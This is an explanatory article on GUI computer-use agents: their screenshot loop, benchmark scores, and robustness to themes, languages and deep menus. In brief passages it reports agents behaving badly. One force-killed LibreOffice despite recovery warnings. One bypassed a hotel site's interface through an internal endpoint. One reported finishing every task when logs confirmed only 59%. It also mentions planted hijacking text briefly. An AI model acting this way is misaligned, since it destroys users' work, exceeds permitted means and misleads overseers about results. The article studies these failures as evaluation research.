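# How GUI agents cope with inconsistent interfaces, deep menus and unexpected software states

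## What a GUI agent does and what makes software hard for it

A GUI agent is an AI system that operates software through its graphical user interface (the windows, menus and buttons that people use). A person states a goal in ordinary language, and the agent clicks, types and scrolls until it judges that it has reached the goal. Developers also call these systems computer-use agents. The AI company Anthropic released an early version, confined to a virtual machine, to developers in October 2024, and its competitor OpenAI followed with one named Operator in January 2025. The consultant Furze (2026) writes in *Computer Using AI is Solved* that by September 2026 both companies were selling agents that run on the user's machine.

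Software that drives other software is much older than GUI agents. Selenium automates web browsers and AppleScript automates Mac applications, and both follow scripts that, for example, find an element by its exact name and then click it. Feng and Chen (2026), in *How Smart Is Your GUI Agent?*, describe such scripts as good at routine repetition and poor at coping with a changed layout. Designers make graphical interfaces for people, so layouts differ between devices, elements move or redraw themselves, and the right action often depends on how things look. An API, the fixed set of commands that one program offers to another, does not vary in these ways. GUI agents use large AI models that take in images as well as text, in the hope that the model can work out what to do from the screen, even one that no script was written to handle.

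### The loop

A small task for a GUI agent might be to add a "dissolve" transition to the first slide of a presentation, so that the slide appears in scattered specks instead of all at once.

The harness, which is the software around the model, takes a screenshot of the presentation program and passes it to the model with the instruction. The model interprets the screenshot, identifying that slide 3 is open, thumbnails of the other slides run down the left, and a row of tabs runs along the top. It then plans to select the first slide, find the transitions, choose "dissolve" and save the file. It starts with the first step, which requires grounding, or turning an intended target ("the first thumbnail") into a screen position or an interface element to act on. The model outputs a command, such as a click at a pair of coordinates. The harness carries it out and takes a new screenshot to start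 the next round.

That second look is often the agent's only evidence that the click landed where it should have and that the program responded. If the agent misreads what it sees, every later step will be based on a mistake.

According to Steelman Labs' *Computer use is far from solved* (2026), a critique from a company developing an alternative, every agent so far runs on some form of this cycle. Some agents take one action each time they look at the screen, and others send a batch. XLANG Lab's *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a test of long computer tasks, reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 made between four and five actions per round when allowed to batch them. It also finished slightly more tasks, 20.6% compared with 18.5% without batching. Batching saves time, but it means that several actions in a row are based on one picture of the screen.

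### What the agent sees, and what it doesn't

An agent can take in an interface in three forms. One is a screenshot, which works with any program that draws on a screen but requires the agent to find its targets in the image. Models have become much better at this. On ScreenSpot-Pro, a test of locating targets in screenshots of professional software, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 92.7%, compared with 76.9% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

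The accessibility tree is a structured text list of the elements on screen. Applications supply it for screen readers, which read an interface aloud to blind users. An entry might give a button's role, its name ("Transitions") and whether it is active. The agent can then pick an element by name instead of guessing its coordinates. But the list's usefulness depends on how well the application's developers labeled the elements, and it may omit controls that a program draws in its own way.

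Web pages offer a third form, the page structure (the document object model, or DOM), a nested description that the browser uses to draw the page. It is exact but often very long, includes elements that visitors can't see, and doesn't exist for most desktop programs. Agents can combine these inputs, but XLANG Lab gave every model in its tests only screenshots.

None of the three contains everything that matters. After the agent chooses "dissolve", the first slide looks the same in the editing window as before. The program may highlight the chosen effect or put a small mark beside the thumbnail, but the transition itself is a setting in the document and shows only when somebody plays the slides. The picture of the slide also doesn't show whether the change has been saved to disk. The part of the software's condition that the screen doesn't show is its hidden state. Two copies of the program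 can show nearly identical screens while one holds a saved change and the other an unsaved one, so a careful agent checks by playing the slide, or by closing the file and opening it again.

Hidden state can cause serious errors in longer tasks. In one of XLANG Lab's tasks, an agent uploaded a software project to a code-sharing site and unknowingly published a secret access key in one of the project's files. In 43 of the lab's 108 tasks, the agent has to find information that the instructions don't give, such as an employee's details from an earlier expense report. The models' scores on tasks of this kind were among their lowest.

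### Three sources of difficulty

Inconsistent design means that the same function looks different or sits in a different place across applications, versions or settings. One presentation program puts transitions in a tab along the top, while another puts them in a side panel. A dark theme or a German menu changes the appearance without changing the function. A person who knows what a transition is can usually cope with these differences. An agent may have learned to click the fourth tab instead of looking for transitions, but the two behaviors look the same when there is only one layout.

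Deep navigation means reaching a command that is not yet on the screen. For example, a gallery of transitions may show only its first row, with "dissolve" further down, so the agent must open the rest of the gallery before it can ground "dissolve". Choosing that effect is a hidden operation, meaning a command that stays out of sight until another action reveals it. The agent has to guess which visible control leads there, and each wrong menu adds at least one round of the loop, plus another to get back out.

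The third difficulty is unpredictable states, which are conditions the task did not call for. For example, the presentation program may open with an offer to recover a lost document because it crashed yesterday. Other examples are permission requests, pop-ups and dropped connections. Agents can handle these interruptions badly. XLANG Lab recorded one that met an unexpected prompt in LibreOffice, a free office suite, and repeatedly killed the application, ignoring its warnings about document recovery. On a real desktop, this could have destroyed someone's unsaved slides.

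How an agent should respond at such a moment depends on how much independence its user has granted. Feng and Chen propose a scale from 0 (no automation) to 5 (full automation). At level 3, an agent that meets an unexpected permission request alerts the user and waits. At level 4, it recovers from routine errors on its own and asks the user only in rare cases, such as a login it cannot complete. They place most agents in practical use between levels 1 and 3, with the newer model-driven ones moving towards 4.

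Deliberate attacks, such as text planted on a web page to hijack the agent, are a different problem from accidental disturbances, such as a recovery dialog, because an attacker adapts to the defence.

### Where the scores stand

OSWorld is the most widely quoted test of GUI agents on desktop software. Its tasks are short, taking an agent about 30 steps and a person a median of about two minutes. On OSWorld-Verified, a corrected release of the test, the human baseline is 72.4%. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 exceeded that baseline in March 2026 with 75% (Future Humanism, 2026), and Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 have since reached 83.4% and 85.0% (R&amp;D World, 2026).

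XLANG Lab released OSWorld 2.0 in June 2026 because it thought those numbers made agents look more capable than they were. The new test has 108 workflows, such as filing an expense claim with receipts scattered across email and a bank's website. The median workflow takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours. Claude Opus 4.7 needed an average of 318 tool calls, or individual commands, per workflow.

Most of the confusion about OSWorld 2.0 comes from mixing up the two scores the lab reports. A grader checks the final state of the machine against each task's checkpoints, which average about 27 per task. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) explains that full completion (the lab's "binary" score) counts a task only if it earns every point, while the partial score averages the credit over all tasks. The best result at launch, by Claude Opus 4.8, was 20.6% on full completion and 54.8% on partial credit. The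 72.6% that OpenAI reported for GPT-6 Astra in September is a partial score, so it should be compared with 54.8%. Comparing it with 20.6% would wrongly suggest that agents had become more than three times as good in a summer. Even the comparison with 54.8% is loose, because OpenAI used a later release of the test and only the tasks that work without internet access.

The first two rows below come from XLANG Lab's own runs, and the rest from Steel.dev, a public leaderboard that records who ran each test and how.

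| Model | Full completion | Partial score | Who ran it, and on what |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 13.0% | 49.5% | XLANG Lab, June release |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20.6% | 54.8% | XLANG Lab, June release |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31.4% | 68.3% | Snorkel AI, a co-author of the benchmark |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 32.0% | 66.9% | Meta, August release, in its own harness |
| GPT-6 Astra | none listed | 72.6% | OpenAI, August release, offline tasks only |
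| Claude Fable 5.1 | 41.7% | 77.9% | Anthropic, August release, with modified tasks and grading |

A reasonable guess for Astra's missing completion rate is about 30%, based on agents with similar partial-credit scores. Sai, an agent from Simular, scored 73.0% on partial credit and finished 28.25% of tasks, while Claude Opus 5 finished 31.4%. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer models. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* advertises better computer use and *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) advertises better vision, but Steel.dev lists no OSWorld 2.0 score for GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2.

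### Solved, or far from it?

Furze concluded in September, from personal use rather than benchmarks, that computer use "has, for the most part, been solved". Furze regularly has a browser agent manage parts of a website, update course materials and do business administration. Scores on short tasks also support this view, with agents above the human baseline since March, as do gains in speed and completion. OpenAI estimates from simulated response times that Astra takes roughly 40 minutes per OSWorld 2.0 task, compared with a median of about 1.6 hours for a skilled person. The share of tasks completed in full has risen from about a fifth to nearly a third within six months, excluding Anthropic's modified run.

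Steelman Labs reached the opposite verdict in July, objecting to how agents complete tasks as well as to how few they complete. When asked to book a hotel suite, GPT-5.5 read the site's source code, found the internal address that accepts reservations and sent one there directly. When asked to combine two images in an image editor, it wrote a script. The company says most tasks went this way, because the models cannot handle an interface as a person does and spend enormous amounts of computation working around clicks. It argues that this matters even when the task gets done, because some work can only be done through the interface, and software can misbehave when used in a way its makers never planned for.

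By XLANG Lab's own count, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 bypassed the visible interface in about a third of tasks across 216 runs, rather than in "most". The lab also gives a different cause for the failures. It found that agents carry out individual actions well but fail because they drop constraints, miss messages that arrive partway through, guess when they should ask, and skip the final check. Longer workflows made this worse. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed 20 to 24% of the workflows that take a person under 45 minutes, and no model in that comparison completed any that take longer than 163 minutes. One of the lab's results does fit the Steelman Labs account rather well. Of the tasks that people find easy, 11.1% were easy for the agents and 44.4% were hard, partly because some depend on quick reactions or on checking a result by eye.

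Tasks that the agents failed to finish were, on average, only about half done. If Claude Opus 4.8 earned full marks on 20.6% of tasks and averaged 54.8% overall, then its unfinished tasks earned about 43% of their credit on average. The same calculation gives about 54% for Claude Opus 5. Full completion is the more useful measure for anyone who has to rely on an agent, since an expense claim with the wrong account code is sent back whatever its partial score. By that measure, short tasks in ordinary software are close to solved and long workflows are not. The long tasks were also expensive, at about $72 each in the best launch run.

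All of these scores come from controlled conditions. XLANG Lab built its own copies of 31 web services, partly to avoid what it calls the "layout drift" of live sites, and every run of a task begins from the same prepared workspace. Without this consistency, nobody could compare two agents. Some tasks deliberately include changes: new information can arrive during 10 of the 108, and the screen keeps changing in 6. But each application appears in only one version, with the same layout every time. An agent that adds the dissolve transition under those conditions has shown that it can do so in one layout, one theme and one language, but its score does not measure whether it could still find the command after the next update.

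## Measuring success across versions and layouts of the same application

Suppose a company wants an agent to add the dissolve transition in a presentation program for all of its staff. Some of them use the program in a light theme with English menus, some use the dark theme, and some use German menus. To find out whether the agent works for all of them, a tester changes only the interface and repeats the task in each configuration enough times to tell a real difference from chance.

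Holding the task fixed means keeping the instruction, starting file, harness, step limit and success check the same. The check should read the saved document, where "dissolve" is the same setting whatever the German menu calls it, rather than rely on the agent's own report. In *WebPageBench*, Emelyanov, Tikhonova and colleagues (2026) built six mock websites that log every meaningful event, such as an item going into a basket, and compared the log with the agents' reports. One agent reported finishing all 152 tasks, but the log confirmed only 59% of them.

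The same websites allow very small changes to the interface. One switch replaces a pop-up calendar with a box where the agent must type the date, without changing the instruction or the success conditions. Of the 87 altered tasks, 82 change exactly one control, so if success drops on one of these, the tester knows which control to examine. Emelyanov and colleagues haven't reported separate results for the altered tasks, so their work so far offers a design to copy but no evidence about how much a calendar affects success.

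### Separating chance from the interface

An agent can fail a task it completed earlier on an identical screen, because the model's output is partly random and page load times vary. Some of the difference in success rate between any two versions is therefore due to chance, and variance can be used to estimate how much. If a success counts as 1 and a failure as 0, the variance of a single run is p × (1 − p), where p is the success rate. This is zero for an agent that always succeeds or always fails, and highest at a success rate of 50%.

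Here are made-up success rates for three versions that are equally common among the staff:

| Version | Success rate | Variance within the version |
|---|---|---|
| Light theme, English | 90% | 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 |
| Dark theme, English | 60% | 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 |
| Light theme, German | 30% | 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 |
| Average | 60% | 0.18 |

The variance within versions averages 0.18. The variance of the three success rates around their average of 60% is 0.06 (the average of 0.3², 0² and 0.3²). These add up to 0.24, which equals the variance calculated directly from the overall success rate of 60% (0.6 × 0.4).

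In this example, a quarter of the variation comes from the interface and three quarters from chance within each version. The interface still matters. The agent fails seven times in ten for the German-speaking staff, and the 60% average is accurate only for people who use the dark theme.

Real tests only estimate these rates, and estimates from a few runs vary widely. With three runs per version, chance would add about 0.04 to the variance between versions in this example, two-thirds as much as the real difference does. With 30 runs, it would add about 0.004.

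### How many runs a claim needs

Pass@k is the share of tasks that an agent solves in at least one of k runs, and all-pass@k is the share it solves in all k. An agent that succeeds 70% of the time has a pass@3 of 97% (1 − 0.3³) and an all-pass@3 of 34% (0.7³). Pass@3 is a fair measure if somebody checks all three attempts and keeps a successful one. For an agent that files expense claims unattended, all-pass@3 is much closer to what the user will experience.

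That calculation assumes a 70% chance on every task. An agent that completed the same 70% of tasks on every run would score 70% on both measures. Real agents fall in between. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) ran an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5 ten times on each OSWorld task. It solved about 78% of the tasks at least once but only about 36% all ten times. Extra runs are most informative on the remaining 42% or so, where the agent succeeded on some runs and failed on others.

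Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues estimate all-pass@k from more than k runs by calculating the share of possible groups of k runs that contain only successes. If a task succeeds in 7 of 10 runs, 35 of the 120 possible groups of three contain only successes, so the estimate is 29%. Cubing the success rate of 0.7 would give 34%, but that method overestimates on average when runs are few.

An agent can succeed in every test run and still be unreliable. With a 5% failure rate, it has a 4.6% chance of succeeding 60 times in a row (0.95⁶⁰), so 60 straight successes rule out only failure rates above about 5%, at 95% confidence. As a rule of thumb, when no run fails, the upper limit on the failure rate is three divided by the number of runs, so a claim that the rate is below 1% needs about 300 runs without a failure. The runs also have to cover the versions in question. If the 60 successes consist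 of 20 in each of three versions, the failure rate in any one version could be as high as about 14%.

Comparing two versions takes even more runs. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in success rate from 90% to 80%, a tester needs about 200 independent runs in each version. Using the same tasks in both versions helps because it removes differences in task difficulty from the comparison. McNemar's test does this by counting the tasks that the agent solves reliably only in the first version and those it solves reliably only in the second. It then divides the square of the difference between these counts by their sum. If 30 tasks get worse and 10 get better, the result is 400 ÷ 40 = 10, well above 3.84, which chance alone would exceed only 5% of the time. If 12 get worse and 8 get better, the result is 0.8, which is too small to show that the versions differ.

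### Why results vary on an unchanged screen

Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues also looked for the causes of the variation within a single version. Random word choice was an obvious possible cause, so they made three smaller models always choose the most likely next word. Removing this randomness does not seem to help every model, since All-pass@3 rose for two of them, from 12.5% to 18.0% and from 15.2% to 20.5%, but fell for the third, from 22.2% to 16.6%.

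Ambiguous instructions mattered more. When told to "make Times New Roman the default font", the GPT-5 agent changed the open document, but the checker tested for a change to the program's own settings. Both readings are reasonable. The researchers rewrote the instructions to state what each checker required. In another experiment, a simulated user explained what had gone wrong after each failed attempt. The researchers also tried giving the agent a plan based on its earlier runs. The figures below are for all-pass@3.

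| Condition | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Kimi 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original instructions | 45.4% | 61.2% | 35.7% |
| Clarified instructions | 57.6% | 67.3% | 38.2% |
| Original instructions, with explanations over up to five retries | 63.2% | 70.6% | 63.4% |
| Clarified instructions and a plan from earlier runs | 61.8% | 63.2% | 43.5% |
| The same, after a second round of planning | 65.1% | 66.2% | 42.4% |

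The third row is a best case, because the simulated user had access to the checker's criteria. The plans also relied on knowing which earlier runs had actually succeeded, yet they still made Claude less reliable. The researchers suspect this is because Claude often solves tasks by writing code, whose effects don't show on the screen and so were missing from the feedback.

Testers comparing versions should first remove any ambiguity from the task instructions. If one layout prominently shows the document's font settings and another the program's settings, an ambiguous instruction will produce different results, and the tester will blame the layout for a problem with the instruction.

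### OpenApps: eight versions of six applications

*OpenApps* (Ullrich, Su and colleagues, 2025) reports a large-scale test of this kind. The team, mostly from Meta, wrote six small working applications: a to-do list, a calendar, a messenger, a map, a shop and a code editor. Editable text files set each application's colors, fonts, wording and contents, so a tester can produce thousands of versions on an ordinary computer.

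The main experiment used fifteen simple tasks, such as adding "buy milk" to the to-do list, in eight app versions. One was the default, and three changed the appearance, using a dark theme, a black-and-white theme and a handwriting-style typeface. Four changed the content, using German text, long descriptions, misleading descriptions, and adversarial text such as a banner stating that the task was already complete. Seven agents made more than 10,000 runs in total. A run counted as a success only if the complete state of the application matched the target, so an agent that added "buy milk" but also deleted another item would have failed.

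Five of the agents averaged as follows over all the tasks. UI-TARS worked from screenshots alone, and the others also received the accessibility tree.

| Agent | Default | Black and white | Dark theme | German | Long descriptions | Adversarial text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 78% | 82% | 81% | 79% | 82% | 81% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 75% | 77% | 69% | 82% | 78% | 75% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 41% | 42% | 5% | 42% | 19% | 23% |
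| Kimi-VL | 21% | 29% | 12% | 2% | 12% | 2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 8% | 5% | 5% | 2% | 14% | 10% |

The headline success rate for Kimi-VL, a small open model, ranged from 63% in its best version to 4% in its worst. Those figures exclude the tasks it solved in no version. Over all fifteen tasks, the range is 29% to 2%, as in the table. The ratio is just as bad, but the larger figures make Kimi-VL look like a fairly capable agent that fails when the menus are in German, when in fact it failed most tasks in every version.

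Success rates for the two strongest agents varied less across the eight versions, from 78% to 84% for GPT-4o and from 69% to 82% for Claude 4 Sonnet. Their success on individual tasks varied much more. Ullrich and colleagues write that success at sending a message fell from 75% to 20% for Claude and from 42% to 0% for GPT-4o, depending on the version. In their detailed results, which are for forwarding a message, Claude succeeded 100% of the time with long descriptions, 75% in German, 22% in the default version and 20% in the dark theme.

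These swings may be partly due to chance. Each version was probably run only a handful of times, given percentages such as 22.22 and 33.33. If Claude's 75% was three successes in four and its 20% was one in five, luck alone would produce a gap that large in that direction about one time in six. The researchers also picked out this task because it had the biggest swing of the fifteen, and the biggest of fifteen noisy measurements tends to be an overestimate. The evidence that versions matter is stronger for the weaker agents, Kimi-VL, Qwen2.5-VL and UI-TARS, whose success often varied more than twice as much across versions as within one, measured by standard deviation.

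### Dark themes, German text and screen resolution

The dark theme cut UI-TARS's success rate from 41% to 5%. On the task of removing a saved place from the map, its success rate fell from 93% to zero. The agent also got stuck more often, averaging about 2.2 loops (repeated sequences of actions) per run, compared with 1.2 in the default version. It opened an application irrelevant to the task in half of its runs, up from a twentieth. Across the experiment, agents averaged 1.5 loops in unsuccessful runs and 0.20 in successful ones.

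The dark theme sharply reduced UI-TARS's success rate only at high resolution. At 1920 × 1080 pixels, the agent succeeded 69% of the time in the default theme and 6% in the dark one. At 1280 × 720 the figures were 63% and 61%, and at 480 × 320 they were 48% and 47%. (These averages are higher than the one in the table above, so they presumably cover a different selection of tasks.) Ullrich and colleagues suggest that low contrast may be to blame, but it should have caused trouble at 1280 × 720 as well.

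Testers naturally change one thing at a time, but this can miss failures that occur only when changes are combined. An agent might pass with the dark theme on the smaller screen and with the light theme on the larger one, yet fail for every user who has the dark theme on the larger screen. Testing all combinations is usually impossible, but testers should include the few that are most common among real users.

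German text reduced Kimi-VL's success rate from 21% to 2% and made no difference to UI-TARS, while Claude did slightly better in German than in English. No version was hard for every agent, so a company that replaces its agent's model can't assume that the same versions will cause trouble.

The accessibility tree seems to offer some protection, since changing the screen's colors doesn't change the tree's text. In a smaller experiment with combined changes, GPT-4o completed every task in all six combinations when it had the tree, but its success rate never exceeded 11% with screenshots alone.

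All of these models are now old (GPT-4o dates from 2024 and Claude 4 Sonnet from May 2025), so the percentages aren't reliable estimates of how an agent bought today would perform.

### Grounding and visual shortcuts

When an agent fails in a dark theme, it may have misread the screen, made a bad plan or clicked in the wrong place. *GUI-Perturbed* (Wang, Sikka and colleagues, 2026) tested click accuracy, or grounding, separately by giving a model one screenshot and one instruction and checking whether it clicked the right element.

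The researchers took 390 steps from archived web pages and displayed each page in four ways: unchanged, with shuffled buttons and a different visual style, at 70% browser zoom, and with smaller text. They varied the instruction independently of the page, so they could see which change caused a failure. A direct instruction names the target ("click the Submit button"), while a relational one describes it by its position ("click the button above 'Email'"). They tested three 7-billion-parameter models that were all built on Qwen2.5-VL and differ only in their later training.

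| Model | Direct instruction | Relational instruction | Direct, 70% zoom | Relational, 70% zoom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTA1-7B | 92.8% | 65.8% | 89.2% | 57.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 86.9% | 45.0% | 83.6% | 40.1% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 91.0% | 35.0% | 84.9% | 29.6% |

Relational instructions lowered accuracy by 27 to 56 percentage points. This matters a great deal in a table with an "Edit" button on every row, where only position distinguishes the right button from the others. It matters less when the target has a unique label, such as "Submit", because an agent can usually refer to it by that label.

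Zooming out lowered accuracy by another 3 to 8 points, a statistically significant fall in 9 of 12 comparisons. The change of style had no such overall effect, but it changed the outcome of 14.9% of predictions, nearly as many as the zoom's 15.5%. Style made 378 predictions worse and 320 better, which almost cancels out, while zoom made 485 worse and 241 better. A tester who looked only at average accuracy would therefore call the models robust to the new style and miss the predictions it made worse.

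Wang and colleagues conclude that the models rely on visual shortcuts, recognizing a control by its shape, color and usual position instead of working out what it does. One model mistook a spreadsheet's formula bar for a browser's search bar, which is also a white rectangle near the top of the screen. Another, told to click the "First Name" text box, clicked the label above it. Such shortcuts work well when a page looks like those in the training data, which explains how a model can score about 90% on a standard grounding test and still fail to find "the button above".

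The zoom result is the weakest part of this argument. At 70% zoom, a target covers only about half its original area, so it is easier to miss whether or not the model relies on shortcuts. However, the researchers saw models click where the target would have been at the original size, which looks very much like a memorized position.

They then tried to fix the problem with further training. They trained a small set of weights added to UI-TARS (a common method called LoRA, which needs little compute) on up to 25,000 examples with altered styles, text sizes and zoom. None of the training mixtures helped on average. Accuracy on unaltered pages stayed about the same with 6,500 examples and fell from 63.3% to 61.4% after three rounds of training on the 25,000 altered examples. Zoom still caused a significant fall in accuracy in 23 of 24 tests of the retrained models. Training on an equally large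 set of real, unaltered examples did no better.

This result is limited because the researchers tried only one training method at one low setting, which changed 0.042% of the model's weights. They say other training might work, and their comparison of models hints at this too. UI-TARS, which learned mostly by imitating correct examples, is worse at relational instructions than the general-purpose model it came from. GTA1 added reinforcement learning, in which the model earns a reward when its click lands on the target, and is much better. But GTA1 also trained on different data, so the reward may not explain all of the difference.

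None of the three is close to the best current models. UI-TARS scores 42.0% on ScreenSpot-Pro, compared with 92.7% for GPT-6 Astra. The experiment shows that a model can score well on grounding while relying on shortcuts, but it doesn't show how much today's leading models still rely on them.

### The same application with different people's content

Two people with the same version of an application can see quite different screens. A company can require everyone to use the light theme, but it can't standardize their chats, saved places and recommended videos. The item one person wants may appear between two others with similar titles.

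In *Can Agents Work for Everyone?*, Park, Shim and Gong (2026) tested this with ten invented users. They filled simulated versions of ten phone applications, such as Spotify, Reddit and WeChat, with content to suit each user's interests. Each application had three kinds of task, which varied in whether the target was an item that every user had or one from that user's own content, and in whether the instruction named the target or only hinted at it ("a gardening post seeking flower ideas"). Six open models with 7 to 30 billion parameters attempted all 1,200 tasks, 120 per user.

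On average, the agents completed 50.0% of the tasks. Averages for individual users ranged from 43.8% to 53.1%, a gap of 9.3 points, some of which is due to chance. Each user's average is based on 720 runs. If all the tasks were equally hard, chance alone would on average produce a gap of nearly six points between the best and worst of ten users. The gap due to chance would be smaller if some tasks were reliably easy and others reliably hard.

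Park and colleagues also used a stricter measure, the share of tasks that an agent completed for all ten users. This is all-pass@10 with a different user in each run. The six agents scored 16.7% to 25.8%, although their ordinary success rates were 47.5% to 53.7%. With only one run per user, the experiment doesn't show how many of those failures would have recurred on a second attempt for the same user.

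The detailed records do suggest that content affects success. The researchers divided each task into steps and compared steps on screens that differ between users with steps on screens that don't, such as a shared navigation bar. The completion rate was about 12 percentage points lower for steps on screens that differ. A typical mistake was opening a post with a similar title when the right one was further down the list, off screen. Other agents picked the wrong video even though the right one was on the screen. Overall success was also lower when the target came from the user's own content (46.6% versus 53.5%), but that difference fell just short of statistical significance.

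Recordings of real phone use agree with the simulation, though they are weaker evidence. Park and colleagues scored the same six models on screens from 83 people and found that success was about 5 points lower where the screen contained text unique to one user. The tasks on those screens also differed, so the text may not be the cause.

Their attempted remedy worked better than the one in *GUI-Perturbed*. They first trained one of the models, Qwen3-VL-8B, on correct demonstrations. This raised its ordinary success from 47.5% to 55.1% but lowered the share of tasks it completed for all ten users from 22.5% to 20.0%. They then added reinforcement learning, in which the model attempted the same task twice for each of two users. An attempt earned a positive signal for getting through steps that the other attempts failed, but only steps on screens that differ between users counted. Ordinary success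 rose to 64.5% and success for all ten users to 27.5%.

The training did not include the ten test users. However, the researchers chose the training tasks partly based on earlier results with those same users, so they call the study exploratory. Even after the gain, the agent failed for at least one of the ten users on nearly three-quarters of the tasks.

### Newer models

Another experiment by Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues comes closest to repeating OpenApps on 2026 models. They changed the OSWorld desktop's wallpaper, cursor size, dock position, icon style and time zone, none of which should matter. Each agent made three runs on the normal desktop. They compared these with a second set of three, made up of the first normal run and one run on each of two altered desktops.

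Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell only slightly on single runs, from 70.2% to 67.5%. Its all-pass@3 fell from 61.2% to 55.7%, a statistically significant net loss of 20 reliably solved tasks. GPT-5 fell from 45.4% to 41.6%, which could be chance, and Kimi 2.5 hardly changed. These effects are far smaller than the collapse of UI-TARS in the dark theme, but the changes were also milder because the applications kept their layout, so the comparison doesn't prove that newer models are more robust. The Claude result does suggest that a cosmetic change can reduce reliability more than average success.

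Replacing the whole application has a much bigger effect. In *Same Tasks, Different Apps*, Tran, Koh and colleagues (2026) ran 100 kinds of task, such as setting an alarm for 6 p.m., in several Android applications each. Of the 52 applications, 11 came from AndroidWorld, an established test of phone agents, and the other 41 were new to the test. A person had to be able to finish each task using only the actions available to the agents.

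Eleven agents working from the instruction alone averaged 38.7% on the AndroidWorld applications and 27.3% on the others. Strong models lost more. On tasks inherited from AndroidWorld, Gemini-3.1-Pro dropped 29.0 points and GPT-5.1 dropped between 13 and 19. Giving agents a general list of steps for the task didn't close the gap. It raised success by 3.2 points in five categories of application and lowered it by 3.5 in the other five. The agents mostly knew what to do but had trouble finding where to do it in an unfamiliar application.

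One explanation is that developers have tuned their agents on AndroidWorld, which made the agents better at those 11 applications in particular. Tran and colleagues also wrote 52 new tasks and found a similar fall (13.8 points, compared with 13.3 on the old tasks, across all 13 agents), so the agents haven't just memorized the old tasks. The original applications may also be easier to use, and the experiment can't separate that effect from familiarity.

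### Whether artificial changes resemble real redesigns

Much of this evidence comes from interfaces that a real company would be unlikely to ship, such as a calendar set in imitation handwriting. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some of their altered pages don't resemble anything on the real web. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026), a review of tests for GUI agents, rates OpenApps as only partly realistic because its applications are purpose-built and lack the full range of functions of commercial ones. Real redesigns also make changes that a theme can't, such as moving commands to other menus, renaming them, and splitting one screen into three.

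In a further experiment, Ullrich and colleagues tested three of the most popular fonts on the web, three popular color schemes, and text in French, Spanish and German. The only task was adding items to the to-do list. GPT-4o with the accessibility tree succeeded every time. UI-TARS did too, except with Roboto, a font that millions of people see every day, where its success rate dropped to 33%. On this easy task, ordinary design choices lowered success rates far less than the artificial ones did.

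The objection mainly casts doubt on the size of the effects, since a normal software update is unlikely to cut an agent's success rate from 63% to 4%. But success also fell in the Android study, which used real applications that people have installed, so the objection gives little reason to doubt that the effects exist. Artificial themes may even understate the harm, since most of them leave every button where it was.

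Other researchers are trying to combine the control of a synthetic test with realistic changes. *TimeWarp* (2026) gives each of its websites six front ends modeled on successive eras of web design, with the tasks and data unchanged. The older designs aren't always harder, because their simpler page structure can help agents that read text. *A Decade in a Day* (2026) runs the same tasks on four actual releases of six applications, but its agents use each release's programmatic interface instead of the screen, so it can't show how agents respond when a button moves.

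A company testing an agent for its own use has an easier job than these researchers because it knows which software its staff run. It can install last year's release and the upcoming beta alongside the current version, set each to the themes and languages its staff use, load realistic content for a few employees, and run the same tasks in all of them.

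## Finding commands inside deep menus and dialogs

*Naive Visual Memory is Not Enough* (Choi, Ko and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent adding a dissolve transition in Impress, LibreOffice's presentation program. This takes a few seconds for anyone who knows that the transition settings open from a small icon in the right-hand sidebar. The agent understood the task but didn't know where the settings were, so it opened the Slide menu at the top of the window and clicked where it expected a submenu for transitions.

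This was a reasonable guess. The agent could not see the transition settings, so it had to rely on the visible names and icons, and programs put the same command under different headings. Microsoft Word, for example, has page margins under "Layout", while LibreOffice Writer has them under "Format". A wrong menu is also hard to recognize because it opens normally and shows commands related to the task, so the agent may spend several more steps there before it has reason to doubt its choice.

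### How the choices multiply

A program with ten menus, each containing ten submenus of ten commands, has 1,000 commands, none of them visible at the start. An agent that ignored the labels would have to open 110 menus and submenus to see every command. Choi and colleagues stopped each run after 50 steps, so their agent had to rely on the labels.

Even an agent that reads labels well will often fail if it has to make several choices in a row. If a task takes six choices and the agent gets each one right 95% of the time, it gets all six right only 74% of the time (0.95⁶). To reach 95% overall, it would need to get each choice right 99.1% of the time.

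This calculation assumes that getting one choice right doesn't change the chance of getting the next one right. Real errors probably cluster, because an agent that doesn't know a program's vocabulary will struggle at every level of its menus. Clustering raises the overall success rate because it leaves more tasks with no errors. The rate could reach 95% if the agent got every choice wrong in the other 5% of tasks. It would fall to 70% if no task ever contained two errors. The calculation also assumes that the agent never corrects itself. If it noticed and backed out of half of its wrong choices, the 74% would rise to 86%.

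*Not All Graphs Are Maps* (Orsini, Ayyoubzadeh and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to measuring the effect of depth. The researchers gave phone agents written routes to screens inside apps. Across 313 runs, the agents reached the right screen 58% of the time when the route had one or two waypoints, 50% with three or four, and 38% with five or more. Based on the midpoints of the first two ranges, each extra waypoint multiplied the success rate by about 0.93. At that rate, agents would succeed only about 65% of the time even with no waypoints, so many of the failures presumably had little to do with length. The researchers also didn't assign the lengths, so the screens at the end of long routes may have had more obscure labels or belonged to more complicated apps.

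No published experiment seems to have varied menu depth alone. *GUI Exploration Lab* (2025) provides a simulator that could do this, because it generates any number of screens with any pattern of links between them. A tester could place the same target two, four or six screens away. But the simulator places icons at random, which leaves out the labels that people mostly go by. A more realistic test could use an office program that lets users rearrange its menus. The tester would move one command from a top-level menu into a submenu, then into a deeper one, and repeat the task at each depth.

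### Four types of failure

Choi and colleagues sorted the failures of GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, into four types:

- In a cognitive failure, the agent misunderstands the goal or the next step, assumes that a failed action worked, or stops too early.
- In a visual state misunderstanding, it misreads the current screen, for example by believing that a dialog is open when it isn't.
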